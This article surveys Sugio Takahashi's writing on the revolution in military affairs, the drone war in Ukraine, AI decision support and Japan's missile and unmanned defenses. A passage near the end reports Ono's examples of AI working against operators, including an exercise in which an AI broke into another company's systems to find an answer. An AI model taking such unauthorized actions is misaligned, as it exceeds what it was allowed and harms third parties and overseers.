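# Sugio Takahashi on artificial intelligence and emerging technologies in future warfare

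## Takahashi's career and his early work on information technology in war

Sugio Takahashi (高橋杉雄) is a military strategist at the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the research and teaching institute of Japan's Ministry of Defense. NIDS researchers publish in their own names. Takahashi has written about military technology since the early 2000s, first about how computers and networks would change war, and later about the war in Ukraine and the forces Japan would need in the Western Pacific. He is not the journalist Kosuke Takahashi (高橋浩祐), who also writes on drones and Japanese defense.

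According to his NIDS profile, Takahashi earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Waseda University in 1995 and a master's in 1997, and joined the institute that year. He earned a second master's from George Washington University in 2006. By March 2023 he headed the institute's Defense Policy Division. NIDS's staff list of 3 August 2026, *防衛研究所所属研究者専門分野一覧* (2026), shows him as the only person with the title 上席研究官, a senior research post outside the regular departments. It lists his fields as international security, contemporary military strategy and Japan-US relations. Artificial intelligence is a specialty of two other researchers on the list: Kawamura, who studies how AI, cyber, space and the electromagnetic spectrum affect operations, and Ono, who works mainly on the economics of war. Takahashi came to technology as a strategist, and early in his career he focused on computer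 networks.

### The revolution in military affairs

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a large change in how armies fight. In the most widely cited definition, by the American strategist Andrew Krepinevich, an RMA happens when militaries apply new technology to many of their systems, combine it with new operational concepts and adapt their organization, altering the character of conflict and sharply raising fighting power. 塚本 sets out this definition for Japanese readers in *軍事における革命（RMA）の理論的考察*. The usual historical examples are the mass army of the French Revolution, the German blitzkrieg and the atomic bomb.

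In the 1990s, strategists focused on the "information RMA" (revolution in military affairs). Soviet analysts had the idea first, in the late 1970s, when they concluded that better computers and sensors would soon make NATO's forces far more capable. The 1991 Gulf War then made it popular in Washington. NIDS's *情報RMAと東アジアの戦略環境* (2001), a chapter on the information RMA and East Asia, gave a detailed Japanese account of how the information RMA works.

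The process starts with sensors that find the target. In the Gulf War, an American radar aircraft, the E-8 JSTARS, tracked Iraqi tank units from the air, and night-vision equipment made Iraqi soldiers visible in the dark. A network then sends the target's position to every unit that might use it, while the position is still correct. A precision weapon strikes almost as soon as the target appears. Whichever service has the best-placed launcher fires the weapon, so joint command of land, sea and air forces becomes routine. The US Air Force already had a working data network of this kind, called JTIDS. A fighter's own radar gives away its position, but a pilot on JTIDS can leave the radar off and attack using data from a warning aircraft. The US Navy likewise wanted each ship to be able to fire at a target that only another vessel or an unmanned aircraft had detected.

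Precision weapons also make it dangerous to keep troops close together, since one strike can destroy them all. Units therefore have to be small and far apart, and commanders need a good network to control them. Long-range weapons let these scattered units concentrate their fire without gathering in one place. But the army then depends on its network, which becomes a target itself. NIDS expected "information" to become a new dimension of combat beside land, sea and air. It also expected unmanned aircraft to take over much battlefield reconnaissance and surveillance, and machines to do simple, dangerous jobs such as clearing mines.

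People tend to forget the last step, reforming organization and tactics. In the English edition of the chapter, NIDS (2001) described the American effort as "designed not just to equip troops with new weapons and information" but also to carry out such reform. Under the US Army's 1998 plan, for example, a heavy division would shrink from 18,000 soldiers to 15,700 and give up some of its tanks and other direct-fire weapons. The Army was counting on digital command to let the division move and concentrate fire quickly enough to make up the loss. 塚本 points out that such reform is especially hard for armed forces because they are bureaucracies with rigid hierarchies and strongly resist change.

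### A defensive version for Japan

Takahashi's first publications on the subject dealt with the United States. In 2002 he wrote about the information revolution in military affairs (RMA) and the Bush administration's plans for defense transformation, in an essay for a book on that administration's defense policy. That year he also published an article on American missile defense and international security in a "post-MAD" era. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in turn. In 2004 he published two pieces on Japan. One, in Japanese, covers the RMA's impact on the country's defense policy. The other, *The Japanese Perception of the Information Technology-Revolution in Military Affairs* (Takahashi, 2004), is a chapter in an American volume on how Asian countries were responding to the new technology.

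The chapter's subtitle, "Toward a Defensive Information-Based Transformation", states the position that Japan should adopt the information RMA in a form that suits a country whose forces exist for defense. Takahashi's references fit that reading. He cites Krepinevich and Admiral William Owens, one of the RMA's chief American advocates, as well as Colin Gray, a strategist wary of technological explanations of war, and Peter Katzenstein, known for his work on the norms behind Japanese security policy. He also cites the Office of Strategic Studies of the Defense Agency (now the Defense Ministry), which had produced Japan's first official study of the subject in September 2000.

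That study and the 2001 NIDS chapter contain the detailed case for a defensive transformation. The institute published its chapter without naming an author, so the reasoning that follows is the agency's and the institute's, and should not be credited to Takahashi point by point.

According to NIDS, the Defense Agency gave four reasons for taking the RMA seriously: a force that had gone through the change would suffer fewer casualties, it would have the advantage over one that had not, Japan had world-class information technology, and its American ally was already committed. The agency called the RMA a strong option but left open whether the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's armed forces, would pursue it. It also said that Japan could not copy the American design. The United States wanted the RMA to keep forces forward in distant regions and project power into them, whereas Japan had an "exclusively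 defense-oriented policy". Under that policy, Japan uses force only after an attack and limits both the force it uses and the force it owns to the minimum needed for self-defense.

NIDS argued that such a policy made the RMA more useful to Japan. A country that waits for the attack may have to fight on its own soil, among its own people and property, so it has more reason than most to want weapons that hit only their targets. Japan can also expect to fight near its own territory, rather than anywhere in the world as the United States must be ready to do, so it can pack that one area densely with sensors. The institute proposed that Japan build on the resulting awareness of its home theater, emphasize precision attack, and change its tactics and organization to match, all on the premise of joint operations with US forces.

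The agency listed seven principles for the SDF: information, jointness, speed, interoperability, efficiency, protection and flexibility. They are general enough to justify almost any purchase. Only jointness and interoperability impose real constraints, since jointness requires the three services to give up some control over their own operations, and interoperability makes Japanese equipment depend on American choices. NIDS said the RMA would bring the biggest change since the founding of the Defense Agency and the SDF.

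The constitution restricted long-range strike less than is often assumed. According to 宮岡 (2024), in *日本の反撃能力保有に至る政治過程に関する考察、一九九九―二〇二二年*, the government had held since the 1950s that a strike on an enemy's bases was constitutional if it met the three conditions for self-defense, but had chosen as a matter of policy not to own the means. So when Japanese planners left long-range strike out of their RMA around 2000, they were following a political choice that a later cabinet could reverse. In December 2022 a cabinet reversed it and decided to acquire "counterstrike capability", the ability to hit military targets on an attacker's territory in response to an attack.

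Working with American forces was the harder problem, and the evidence came from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. According to NIDS, America's allies flew 47 percent of the strike missions, but US forces flew 71 percent of the support missions (refueling, air control, surveillance and jamming) that made the strikes possible. Many European air forces had few precision weapons or none. Communication was also difficult. NATO owned 1,200 secure telephones of one type, but only 72 were in the southern theater, and most of those were in use in Bosnia. The phones were also incompatible with the type the Americans used.

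Japan faced the same gap without NATO's standing headquarters to manage it. It could buy its own sensors but had little prospect of matching the American network, so the more it fought in the new style, the more it would rely on American information. NIDS described this reliance with a phrase from Owens and the political scientist Joseph Nye, who wrote in 1996 of an "information umbrella" replacing the nuclear one. Japan could choose to use the RMA for defensive purposes, but the data it needed would come largely from an ally that had built its network for other purposes.

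### People, land and the limits of technology

At a symposium whose proceedings NIDS (2001) published, Owens argued that better information was already revolutionizing war, reducing the need to wear an enemy down and weakening the case for massing large forces. Other participants questioned whether technology would ever remove "friction" and the "fog of war", Clausewitz's terms for the accidents and uncertainty that upset plans.

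Colonel H. R. McMaster of the US Army put the objection more sharply in 2005. A NIDS commentary by another of its researchers reduces it to two points. The first is that people do the fighting, and under stress and with their preconceptions intact, they will misread a situation however good their data is. The second is that somebody has to control the ground, which a military that can only launch precision weapons cannot do. McMaster argued that military power comes from combining different services and branches, each doing what the others cannot.

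Part of this criticism does not apply to the more careful versions of the theory. Krepinevich's definition already includes organization and operational concepts, and the institute had written in 2001 that ground troops remain the final means of coercion in a conflict. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *War in Ukraine highlights importance of cutting-edge technology in conflict* argues that the outcome depends on whether a whole military uses its technology well and on its organizational culture, which is close to what the RMA's better theorists had always said. McMaster's first point is harder for the theory to accommodate, because if commanders misjudge what they see, a faster network only carries their mistaken orders to the weapons sooner.

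Takahashi gave his own answer much later, in the first chapter of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *War 3.0* (2024), which came out of a study group he chaired on space, cyberspace and deterrence. He writes that technology is "nothing more than a means for the state's strategies". He argues that thinking about deterrence has to start with what one wants to deter, which depends on politics. During the Cold War, the aim was to deter a nuclear war between two superpowers. After 2001 it was to deter terrorism, and since about 2010 it has again been to deter attack by a great power. Each shift changed the military problem more deeply than any new device did.

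He then applies the point to the newest technologies. A strategy joins ends, ways and means, and the highest ends lie in physical space because that is where people live. China's goal is the island of Taiwan, and no position in cyberspace would achieve that. Satellites and cyber attacks therefore matter as multipliers that strengthen one's own land, sea and air forces or weaken the opponent's. On this view McMaster is right about land, but technology is still important because a multiplier can decide a contest between similar forces. The argument does not address McMaster's first point, about the stressed commander, because it concerns what states want from technology rather than what happens when soldiers use it.

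### How the early expectations turned out

In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation volume, Takahashi criticizes one of the RMA debate's main assumptions. He writes that the Americans who forecast the information RMA in the 1990s expected large regular wars like the one in the Gulf. In the 2000s and 2010s the United States instead fought irregular wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts the mistaken forecast as one reason it struggled there. His criticism doesn't extend to the RMA's mechanism, since a network built to find tanks may work well and still be of little use against insurgents. Regular war has since returned in Ukraine, and he thinks a war over Taiwan or Korea would probably take that form too. He concludes that great-power competition will continue, but that nobody can say with confidence whether the next conflict will be a full-scale war, a hybrid one, or pressure in the "gray zone"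 just short of armed attack.

The other expectations came from the wider Japanese debate around 2001, and their record is mixed. Information did become a field of combat in its own right. Takahashi's 2024 chapter deals with cases such as Chinese jamming of satellite navigation around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. The patrol boats affected there would belong to the coast guard, not the SDF. Japan also acquired precision weapons, including the satellite-guided bomb that American aircraft had used over Yugoslavia. In *The U.S. Revolution in Military Affairs and Japan*, Maruo uses that purchase to study how the RMA affects an ally's security policy, and remarks that few scholars have examined the RMA's effects on alliances or on Japan.

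Japan's military networks lagged behind its weapons. The Japan Times commentary *Quiet changes in Japan's defense* (2008) judged that Japan had so few sensors and command systems of its own that it could take only "sub-optimal advantage" of the RMA until it had guaranteed access to American data. The concern has since shifted to whether Japan can keep such data safe. Hughes and Ogi (2026) warn that without better information security, Japan's plans to upgrade the SDF and cooperate more closely with the United States "may prove illusory". The unmanned systems that NIDS expected in 2001 have been even slower to arrive. In March 2026, Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026) still described "drastic unmanning and automation" as something for the SDF to pursue.

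## What the war in Ukraine shows about drones and AI

In June 2023 Takahashi published a paperback about the war, *ウクライナ戦争はなぜ終わらないのか* ("Why Doesn't the War in Ukraine End?"), which he edited and co-wrote. The National Diet Library's catalogue credits him with the first chapter, on why the war began. Junichi Fukuda wrote the second, on what the failure to deter Russia means for the Taiwan Strait, and Yasuhito Fukushima wrote the third, on the war in space. The catalogue names no author for the fourth, on fighting in "new domains". A cybersecurity specialist at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation may have written it, since his profile there lists the book among his joint works. The catalogue's list may also be incomplete, so Takahashi could have written more than the first chapter.

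The book's subtitle is "Total War in the Digital Age". "Total war" usually means a conflict in which a state puts its whole economy and population behind the fighting, as in the two world wars. The publisher's summary describes an account of how war has changed and how to end the war in Ukraine, with deterrence and a possible Taiwan crisis in mind. It doesn't explain the subtitle, so it is unclear what Takahashi thinks is digital about this total war, or whether he or the publisher chose the words.

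Takahashi came closer to the subject of AI in *SFアニメと戦争* ("SF Anime and War", September 2024), which compares war in Japanese animated science fiction with real war. According to Our Star Blazers' *SF anime and war book report*, the fourth chapter covers weapons, the fifth covers artificial intelligence, and the book ends with a conversation between Takahashi and Yoshiyuki Tomino, the director of *Gundam*. Takahashi's comments in a blog post about the illustrations reflect his tastes as a strategist and have no bearing on whether a machine should choose its own targets. He explains that he stressed the realism of *Space Battleship Yamato*, a series full of mass-produced weapons. He also praises the maneuvering before its fictional Battle of Saturn, when one side's carriers surprise the other's and force that side into a fleet battle.

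Apart from that chapter title, a limited search found nothing by Takahashi on drones, AI, autonomous weapons or human control of lethal force, though he may well have written or spoken about them. In 2024 he called satellites and cyberattacks multipliers. He was not writing about drones, but his general position can still be tested against the battlefield by asking whether drones also make guns and infantry more effective or instead replace them.

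### Finding and hitting targets

A small reconnaissance drone sends live video to an operator, who passes the target's position to a gun crew, watches where the shells land and corrects the aim. If the drone carries explosives, the operator can fly it into the target instead. One cheap machine is then both the sensor and the weapon, whereas the American design of the 1990s needed a radar aircraft, a data network and a missile.

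Ukraine had good reason for turning to drones on an industrial scale, because Russia began the war with far more conventional weapons. Keishi Ono, the NIDS specialist on the economics of war, compares the two militaries before the invasion in his August 2026 lecture slides, *戦争と技術進歩*. Russia's ground forces had 5,000 field guns to Ukraine's 1,800 and 2,900 tanks to Ukraine's 900, and its air force had ten times as many combat aircraft.

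| Year | Ukrainian drone production, according to Ono |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,000 |
| 2023 | 800,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | 4 million |
| 2026 (planned) | 7 million |

The 2025 figure works out at about 11,000 drones a day. Ono puts Russian production that year at 3 to 4 million, so Ukraine's lead in numbers was small or nonexistent. Ukraine spreads the work among small firms, private workshops and universities, and keeps costs down with civilian parts, while Russia relies on state companies and big factories, with Iranian and Chinese technology. Each drone needs from a few dozen to about 300 semiconductors. Russia cannot make enough of them, so it smuggles in Western chips through third countries or strips them out of imported consumer goods.

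Drones have replaced the front line in Ukraine with what Ferdiko (2026), in *Is Ukraine the future of war?*, describes as a "kill zone" 40 km deep. For comparison, Yu Koizumi (2021), in *新テクノロジーと安全保障の将来像*, a study of new technology and security, recalls that artillery in Napoleon's time could break up a cavalry charge only within about 150 meters. By the mid-1890s the distance was 1,500 meters and the charge was close to impossible. Defenders gained the upper hand, a single great battle could no longer decide a war, and the result in Europe was the attrition of 1914–18. Drones may be having a similar effect in Ukraine, because thousands of cameras can see an army gathering for a breakthrough.

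Drones also reach far behind the front. Japan's Defense Science and Technology Board, which advises the Defense Ministry, notes in *AI技術進化に伴う安全保障環境の変化について* (2026) that Ukraine's exploding drones struck Russian bombers and radar aircraft. Ono adds that a Ukrainian unmanned boat shot down a Sukhoi fighter in May 2025. In both cases Ukraine, which has a weak air force and almost no navy, destroyed expensive aircraft that it could hardly have reached by conventional means.

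The case for the importance of guns and shells is strongest in the war's first year. Koichiro Takagi's 2022 analysis, *領域横断作戦の観点からのロシア・ウクライナ戦争の教訓*, describes how Russia ran short of precision weapons. From May to early July 2022, the fighting in eastern Ukraine became a traditional land battle, with large, organized artillery bombardments. New technology was present throughout, but ammunition stocks determined what kind of battle the armies fought. This was before drones were mass-produced, so it is weak evidence about the war in 2026.

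In *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a later assessment from RUSI, the London defense institute, an analyst credits better use of drones with part of an improvement in Ukraine's defense, but gives "much more" of the credit to combining drones with infantry, artillery and other tools. This is what one would expect of a multiplier, and it also fits McMaster's case for combining different branches.

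### Robots on the ground

Ground robots are harder to fit into that picture, because some of them do a soldier's job. Ono reports that unmanned vehicles carry 75 percent of supplies at the Ukrainian front, that they could already replace an estimated 30 percent of the infantry, and that the long-term goal is 80 percent. Hauling ammunition through a kill zone is dangerous and fairly simple, much like mine clearing, which NIDS in 2001 expected machines to take over.

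Attacks without soldiers have also happened. *The future of war* (Singer and Tavberidze, 2026) discusses the battle of Lyptsi in the Kharkiv region, where Ukraine took a Russian trench although "no humans crossed the battle line". This may have been the first fully robotic assault in modern warfare. Ono lists two more firsts: in January 2026 Russian soldiers surrendered to an unmanned ground vehicle, and in July 2026 Ukraine carried out a landing with only unmanned boats and vehicles.

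These events weaken McMaster's objection that technology cannot take ground, but they do less to weaken his point about controlling it. A force that holds a position for months has to repair its equipment, guard prisoners, deal with civilians and respond to the enemy's next moves, and a handful of successful assaults is no evidence that robots can do all of that. Soldiers were also still steering the machines from somewhere safer, which is a large gain for an army short of infantry but still ties up people.

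### Jamming and communications

Most drones depend on radio, which is easy to disrupt. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that carries the operator's commands or the drone's video. Satellite navigation is especially vulnerable because its signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A drone can fall back on inertial navigation, which calculates its position from its own movements without an outside signal, but small errors add up over a long flight.

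Ukraine's long-range drones combine satellite and inertial navigation. Ono describes a third method, in which the drone carries a Russian SIM card and uses Russia's mobile phone network to correct its position and send back flight data. Russia has responded by shutting down parts of the network or reducing its power, which also disrupts service for Russian phone users. It has also copied the method by putting Ukrainian SIM cards in its own drones.

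Ukrainian units have relied heavily on Starlink, the commercial satellite service run by the American company SpaceX. A small terminal connects to satellites in low orbit, so a unit can send video and orders without a telephone line or a radio mast nearby. Ono also expects very small satellites to take on surveillance and communications. A satellite link destroys nothing by itself. It lets a gun crew act on what a distant drone has seen, but the picture is useless without the crew and its shells. Of all the technologies in the war, satellite communications best fit Takahashi's idea of a multiplier, which he wrote about with satellites in mind.

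The link also creates dependence, as NIDS had foreseen for Japan. Ukraine needs a private company's network as well as its allies' intelligence.

Baluyevsky and Pukhov (2026) write in *The Digital War Is the New Reality* that the ability to use drones is growing faster than the ability to defend against them. Yuri Baluyevsky was chief of Russia's General Staff from 2004 to 2008, and Ruslan Pukhov directs a defense research center in Moscow, so they offer an informed Russian view. They attribute the "drone revolution" to small, cheap components and better networks. They think AI will be important but "will likely remain secondary for a long time".

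### AI for recognizing targets and advising commanders

Image recognition software learns what a tank or a gun looks like from large numbers of labeled pictures, then searches new images for similar patterns. It can sort drone and satellite footage faster than human analysts. It can also help counter jamming, since a drone that recognizes its target can finish the attack after losing contact with the operator.

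These systems can be unreliable. At a NIDS symposium in December 2021, the security scholar Michael Raska warned in *軍事におけるAIの波* that an enemy can feed such a system false data to make it draw the wrong conclusion. Koizumi describes a similar problem on the battlefield. If soldiers know which behavior a machine classifies as surrender, they can imitate it and attack when they get close. An army might then stop trying to tell who is really surrendering and let its machines fire on everyone, which Koizumi thinks could make military sense to an authoritarian state.

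According to Ono, each military drone still needed its own operator as of August 2026. Civilian displays have flown almost 16,000 drones at once, but on planned routes, in friendly skies and without jamming. Bateman and Feldstein (2026), in *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, call drones a defining weapon in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, and ask why full autonomy has not appeared. Unreliable recognition is probably one reason. Cost may be another, because a human pilot is an inexpensive way to guide a cheap drone as long as the radio link holds. If jamming improves, the balance will shift toward autonomy.

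Decision support, meaning software that sorts information or proposes actions while a human commander decides, has moved faster. In *指揮統制支援と無人アセットへのAI活用推進* (2026), the Defense Science and Technology Board says AI can now help a headquarters by merging large amounts of information as it arrives, predicting how the situation will develop, and suggesting courses of action. Ono gives figures for the time and labor saved, but he connects them with an attack on Iran rather than with Ukraine.

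| Task | Human staff | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing information | 300 people for 100 days | 90 minutes |
| Planning an operation | Hours to days | 8 minutes |
| Assessing damage after a strike | Minutes to tens of minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Selecting targets | 2,000 people | 200 people |

The slides give no method for measuring these figures, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude. The last row still stands out because choosing what to hit takes 200 people, and a mistake at that step does the most harm. Ono worries that humans will have no time to check the machine's proposals and will merely approve them.

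Ono illustrates the time pressure with the automatic gun that is a warship's last line of defense against missiles. In his example, the gun detects a missile 5,000 meters away, 15.6 seconds before impact, and opens fire with 7.8 seconds left. Human control here already means writing good rules in advance, because there is no time for discussion. The next generation of missiles will cut the time from detection to impact to a third or a quarter of that, about four or five seconds. By contrast, the new unmanned fighters from Australia, Turkey and the United States find, track and aim at a target by themselves, but a person gives the order to fire.

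Official policy covers only part of this range. Kojima (2026), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, reports that the Defense Ministry's AI guidelines of 27 November repeat Japan's position that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. That position would still allow a headquarters where officers approve an AI's target list every few minutes, which is the situation that worries Ono.

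Ono also raises the possibility that an AI will work against its operators. One of his examples is a story told at a May 2023 conference, in which an American drone attacked its operator for preventing it from scoring points. This is poor evidence, since the US Air Force denied running any such simulation and the officer who told the story later called it a thought experiment. Ono's second example, from July 2026, is better. An AI in a cyberattack exercise broke into another company's systems to look for the answer. It pursued a legitimate task by means nobody had authorized, which is a more realistic danger for a military planner than a rebellion.

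### Where Koizumi and Ono differ from Takahashi

Koizumi, a specialist on the Russian military at the University of Tokyo, is close to Takahashi. They wrote a book with two other authors, which Our Star Blazers' *Book notes, January 2025* (2025) lists as *Godzilla vs. the Self-Defense Forces*. Both reject the idea that better technology decides wars by itself. Takahashi starts with the state's aims, while Koizumi starts with the opponent and argues that people determined to fight will copy a new weapon, neutralize it or avoid facing it. Richard Gatling hoped that his machine gun would save lives by allowing smaller armies, and early enthusiasts for air power expected bombing to save lives too, but neither did. The contest over SIM cards in Ukraine is a good recent example of opponents adapting to each other's technology.

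In 2021 Koizumi was certain that AI-controlled lethal weapons would eventually appear, and doubted that ethical restraint would hold once an enemy used them. He cites the Hague conference of 1899, which banned attacks from the air for five years. By 1914 Europe's armed forces had 700 aircraft.

Koizumi's judgment on Ukraine has aged less well. In July 2022, he concluded in *ロシアの対ウクライナ戦争* that drones and information campaigns had brought some novelty to the war without greatly changing its classic character. Ukraine made 5,000 drones that year and 800 times as many in 2025. He was partly right, because the war is still a long struggle of attrition between two states. But his own example of artillery shows that longer reach on the battlefield can change what kind of war is possible, and a 40 km kill zone is such a change. Takahashi's multiplier argument fits the new numbers better, because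 even a very large multiplier depends on what it multiplies.

Ono's figures challenge Takahashi's argument more strongly. If robots can take over most of an infantry unit's work, they are replacing soldiers rather than making them stronger, and a country with few young people could in principle build an army around machines. The evidence supports this for transport and some assaults, but not yet for the force as a whole, which still needs a pilot for every drone.

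Ono does not expect technology to settle the matter. He ends with the Japanese officers of the 1930s and 1940s, who knew more about their profession than their predecessors in the Meiji era (1868–1912) but had a narrower view of the world. He attributes the earlier generation's better judgment to a broad education. This is relevant to McMaster's point about commanders who misread a situation. An officer with eight minutes to review an AI's plan has to notice what is wrong with it, and by Ono's account technical training is not enough for that.

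## Missiles, unmanned systems and AI in Japan's defense

Takahashi (2022), in *Japan Facing the Political Choices in an Era of Great Power Competition*, described his view of the military balance between China, the United States and Japan. The text is the Japan chapter of NIDS's annual *East Asian Strategic Review* and appeared under his own name, so the arguments are his. He wrote it before the cabinet adopted a new defense strategy in December 2022, and before his 2023 book on strategy, 『現代戦略論』. Most of the chapter concerns money, missiles and the American alliance. It mentions unmanned technology once, as one cause of change in air warfare, and does not mention AI.

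### China's advantage in a short war

Takahashi writes that the United States would still be stronger than China if it brought in forces from all over the world, but that this would take six months to a year. He thinks China has a growing chance of winning a short war fought only with forces already in the Western Pacific, partly because it has deployed so many short- and medium-range ballistic missiles and cruise missiles. He cites a US congressional commission that warned in 2018 of a possible "decisive military defeat" by China or Russia.

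China's precision-guided ballistic missiles are especially dangerous to air forces. Aircraft spend most of the day on the ground, as Takahashi points out, and the missiles can probably hit them there. In the 1990s, the United States was almost the only country with precision weapons. Now that China has them too, an air force could lose much of its strength on the ground.

In *Thinking about Deterrence for Japan and Stability in Asia*, Murano describes how an attack on Taiwan might exploit this. China would begin with cyberattacks, jamming and missile salvos against air bases and ports in Japan and Guam. Once the defenders had used up their interceptors, it would send in aircraft and warships to control the sea and air as far as the first island chain, the islands running from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Murano counts more than 1,250 Chinese intermediate-range missiles.

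American help could also take longer than Takahashi assumed. *China's long-range DF-27 missiles are a game changer*, from the Institute of Geoeconomics, warns that China could use this newer missile against the bases reinforcements would come from, and recommends hardening facilities as far away as the US West Coast.

Takahashi attributes the shift in the balance to spending. He compares East Asia's four main military budgets, using figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

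| Share of the four budgets combined | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 36% | 65% |
| Japan | 38% | 17% |
| South Korea | 11% | 13% |
| Taiwan | 15% | 5% |

Japan spent around 5 trillion yen a year throughout, while China's budget went from rough equality with Japan's to 4.1 times its size.

Takahashi argues that Japan is more of a party to the competition with China than the United States is, and he rejects the worry among some Japanese that their country will be dragged into a contest between two other powers. In his view, Washington and Beijing are competing over "hegemony", which is abstract enough that they could in theory strike a bargain. If Taiwan's status stayed as it is, the United States could pull its defenses back east of Guam and tolerate Chinese dominance west of the first island chain. Japan has no such option because its disputes with China are over particular places,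 the Senkaku Islands and the gas fields of the East China Sea.

### Takahashi's "theory of victory"

Japan wants to preserve the status quo, and Takahashi notes that it can do so through defensive operations alone. That makes it a natural candidate for deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail.

To estimate how much this would cost, he applies to budgets the military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's force. He suggests that Japan spend at least a third, but a little less than half, of what China spends. At 2020 levels, 7 trillion yen would have brought Japan to about a third and 10 trillion to about half. He expects China's budget to keep growing, so he thinks a third could soon mean 10 trillion.

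Takahashi presents this rough calculation as "one way to think of it". The rule concerns forces that meet in battle, and budgets are a poor measure of them. China's budget also pays for nuclear weapons and troops on the Indian border, and the comparison leaves out American forces. The one-third figure is more useful as a political benchmark than as an estimate of what Japan would need to hold the Senkakus.

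Takahashi warns against raising defense spending just to reach a target figure, and says the government must first explain which forces it wants and what they would achieve. He calls this a "theory of victory", an account of how a country would fight to achieve its aims if deterrence failed. It is more specific than a military strategy but less detailed than an operational plan. Planners can use it to identify which capabilities are essential and where they fall short.

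He calls on Japan and the United States to develop such a theory together. He does not propose one in the chapter, but his premises narrow the choices. If China is strongest in the first months, Japan has to keep enough bases, ships and missiles working to prevent a Chinese victory before American reinforcements arrive.

Takahashi says Japan has some ability to stop ballistic missiles, but the same system cannot stop low-flying cruise missiles, and hypersonic weapons are more likely to get past it because they maneuver inside the atmosphere. He expects Japan to need new equipment to counter hypersonic weapons. He also recommends research on directed energy weapons, such as lasers, to follow today's interceptors.

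He also wanted the allies to discuss ground-launched missiles. Until 2019 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty barred the United States and Russia from having any with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, while China, which never signed it, built up its own. Takahashi asks, but does not answer, what such missiles would do better than sea-launched ones for a country surrounded by water, and which types would be worth deploying.

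American thinking had meanwhile shifted in a way that makes Japanese territory more important. Twenty years earlier, according to Takahashi, the Pentagon favored "stand-off" forces, which strike from outside an enemy's range. As China's reach grew, strategists turned to "stand-in" forces, which operate from well-protected bases inside that range. Another idea, "Archipelagic Defense", would place anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on land to create the same kind of barrier against Chinese ships and planes that China has built against American ones.

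Murano goes further than Takahashi by naming specific weapons. He wants truck-mounted anti-ship missiles with ranges of 750 to 1,000 km, because trucks are harder to find than runways and can keep firing after the air bases are out of action. He also wants ballistic missiles that could temporarily close China's coastal airfields. China has too many mobile launchers to destroy them all at the start of a war, but it could not safely move troops across the strait without control of the air. Murano's proposals form a fairly complete theory of denial and offer one possible answer to Takahashi's question.

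### How decoys exhaust interceptors

According to a NIDS commentary, Japan spent about 100 billion yen a year on ballistic missile defense for almost two decades. Murano explains that intercepting missiles gets harder as the attacker improves. The defender needs at least one interceptor for every incoming missile, and preferably far more, while the attacker can launch many missiles at once or mix in cheap decoys.

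This example is an illustration and does not come from Takahashi. A defender has 80 interceptors and fires two at each incoming missile, which is enough to engage 40 missiles. Each interceptor hits with probability 0.7. Both miss with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so a pair destroys its target 91 percent of the time. If 60 missiles arrive, the defender destroys about 36 and about 24 get through, 20 of them because the defender has run out of interceptors.

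The attacker now adds 40 harmless drones that look exactly like missiles on radar. The defender still engages 40 targets, but only 24 of them, on average, are real missiles. It destroys about 22, and about 38 get through, which is 14 or 15 more than without the drones.

| Case | Missiles that get through, on average |
|---|---|
| 60 missiles | 24 |
| 60 missiles and 40 decoys | 38 |
| The same attack, with one interceptor per target | 26 |
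| 40 missiles and 40 decoys, after the defender destroys 20 missiles before launch | 22 |

A defender short of interceptors does better to fire one at each incoming missile rather than two. But each missile it targets then has a 30 percent chance of surviving instead of 9 percent, which is hard to accept if the missile might carry a nuclear warhead.

The last row shows the basic argument for counterstrike, since the attacker's decoys don't help a missile that never launches. The hard part is finding 20 mobile launchers in time. Software that could tell every decoy from every missile would also help, bringing the number back down to 24. In this example, that would help the defender almost as much as a successful strike on the launchers, and sorting decoys from missiles may be the clearest use for AI in the kind of war Takahashi describes.

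### From long-range missiles to drones

In December 2022 the cabinet adopted a National Defense Strategy to replace the older program guidelines. Oguma, in *防衛戦略の変化と継続性*, a study in NIDS's journal, reads it as a strategy of denial that relies above all on counterstrike and the ability to keep fighting. This is close to the strategy that follows from Takahashi's premises. The Government of Japan wrote that strengthening the country's own defenses was "the very way" to improve deterrence and the alliance, a point Takahashi had also made.

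Spending has also moved toward Takahashi's figure of 10 trillion yen. The Defense Ministry has requested a record 8.89 trillion yen for fiscal 2027, and the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV cites Japanese officials who think the final budget could reach about 10 trillion. But Takahashi tied his figure to China's budget, so the same sum buys less security if China's spending has risen since.

The strategy was slower on unmanned systems, giving Japan about ten years to work out how to fight with them. Hideki Tsuchimoto, who ran the ministry's procurement agency when the cabinet adopted the strategy, now thinks that is too late. In an interview with 伊藤 (2026), *ドローン｢国産3割｣は組み立て段階の話？*, he says the war in Ukraine and the fighting in the Middle East changed things faster than planners expected. His first point is that a cheap drone can force the other side to use up an expensive interceptor.

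The government has since sped up. Japan's Ministry of Defense put 100.1 billion yen in its 2026 budget for SHIELD, a system of unmanned coastal defenses that it wants in place during fiscal 2027. One of the ministry's slides shows operators in rear areas attacking with FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The ministry's 2026 white paper (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2026) also gives much space to "new ways of warfare", including the mass use of unmanned systems, and contains analyses by NIDS researchers. The European Values Center's *New Volume, Global Story* (2026) describes the white paper as shifting emphasis to unmanned systems from missiles, which had come first since 2022.

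SHIELD would help most against ships and troops approaching a Japanese island. Small drones can do little to protect an airfield from ballistic missiles, and in the attack Murano describes, the missiles come first. Japan therefore still needs hardened bases, missile defense and long-range weapons to keep a war from ending early, and SHIELD would serve in the later stage. Takahashi's demand for a theory of victory is useful here because, to meet it, the ministry must say when in a war each system would matter.

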